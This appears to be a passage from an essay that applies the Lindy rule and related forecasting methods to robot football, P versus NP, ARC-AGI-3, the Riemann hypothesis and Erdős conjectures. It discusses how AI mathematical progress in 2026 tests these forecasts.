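The Lindy rule can use calendar age, time at risk or accumulated effort. The next table applies the rule with each measure to robot football, P versus NP and the puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 with its standard harness, all unmet in early December 2026. It gives the median further wait with α = 1 and, for calendar age, Gott's 50 percent range in brackets.

| Challenge | Calendar age | Time at risk | Accumulated effort |
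|---|---|---|---|
| Robot football | 29 years (10 to 88) | 1.5 years | 9 years |
| P versus NP | 55 years (18 to 165) | 1.4 years | 26 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8 months (3 to 25) | 8 months | 6 to 7 months |

Time at risk starts in June 2025 for football, with the robot matches in Beijing, and in July 2025 for P versus NP, with the gold-level olympiad scores. ARC-AGI-3 has been at risk since its release.

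Nobody has measured the effort spent on these challenges, so the last column rests on rough assumptions about how it grows. Effort doubles every ten years for football and grows by 2 percent a year for P versus NP, the rate at which Hisano and Sornette found new conjectures appearing. For ARC-AGI-3 it doubles about every two years, as the number of teams entering ARC competitions did from 2020 to 2026. The rule gives even odds that a challenge will take at least as much more effort as people have already spent on it.

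For P versus NP, the longest answer is about 40 times the shortest. The effort figure also depends heavily on how much work machines do. If AI systems now put as much effort into the problem each year as people do, and their contribution doubles annually, the median wait falls from 26 years to a little over four.

The time-at-risk figure for football is not believable, because robots are still much too weak at the game to beat the world champions by mid-2028. If time at risk starts only when a robot can make a serious attempt, it has not started yet, and the rule gives no forecast.

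Davidson's correction shows why such short records are a poor basis for a forecast. After one failed year, the median further wait is 10 years if the first-year chance of success was set at 1 in 10, and 100 years if it was set at 1 in 100. The forecast depends almost entirely on the initial judgement of difficulty.

The three clocks agree on ARC-AGI-3 because it is so new, but its rapidly rising scores are a better guide than its age to how much longer it will stand. Faisal reports that even in the separate competition for programs that run offline, the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent.

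### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Anthropic announced Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis on 10 August 2026, and Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November. Under the Lindy rule, the chance on 10 August that the problem would be solved by 20 November was about 1 in 600 based on its calendar age, and about 1 in 5 based on its time at risk, counted from the olympiad result.

One problem solved early does not refute a rule that gives only probabilities. Under the rule, about one in 167 problems of that age should be solved each year, and people would naturally talk about that one. The rule had also done well for most of the problem's history. In 1900 the hypothesis was about 41 years old, and a forecast of another 41 years would have been too short by 85. For someone with no knowledge of mathematics, a problem's age is evidence of its difficulty, and it guards against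 the optimism that led Herbert Simon to predict that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

The Lindy rule even copes better with 2026 than a constant hazard does. If one counts from the Clay Institute's announcement in 2000, each of the six Millennium problems still open in January had a 3.8 percent chance of falling during the year. Two or more would fall about one time in 50, compared with one in 700 at a constant 1 percent a year. (A defender could also deny that the hypothesis has fallen. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must give people understanding, which they think the AI proofs have not done.)

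Thomas Bloom's list of 68 Erdős conjectures, fixed in advance, is a harder test of the Lindy rule. Erdős died in 1996, so each conjecture was at least about 30 years old. At that age, the rule predicts that fewer than one would be solved by late November, and at least 18 were. The solutions were not independent of one another, but the rule doesn't account for a period effect that could cause many conjectures to be solved together.

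The Lindy estimate also does not account for signs of progress, so the remaining wait it predicts grows every day a challenge stands. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the August attempt had raised the proven minimum for the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, which human experts had been able to work through. One mathematician called the implications "staggering". These results gave anyone following the subject reason to shorten their forecast.

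Ord points out that an estimate can be well calibrated and still be inaccurate. If someone estimates every year that a challenge will stand for as long again as it already has, half the estimates will be too short and half too long, however long challenges last. For chess, counted from Simon's forecast in 1957, the estimates were too short until about 1977 and too long afterwards. At the start of 1997 the estimate was another 39 years, but Deep Blue won that May.

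The Lindy rule is least reliable when machines are improving quickly. If a challenge's hazard rate rises exponentially as AI models improve, Ord's mixture no longer produces a Lindy effect, and old challenges can be as likely to be met as new ones. Nobody has shown that hazard rates rise this way, but the ages of the problems solved in 2026 fit that pattern better than they fit the Lindy rule.

Failed attempts by current models are more informative than a challenge's age. The 56 conjectures that Astra failed to solve on every attempt are probably harder for it than conjectures of the same age that no model has tried. But this evidence goes out of date when a better model arrives, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.
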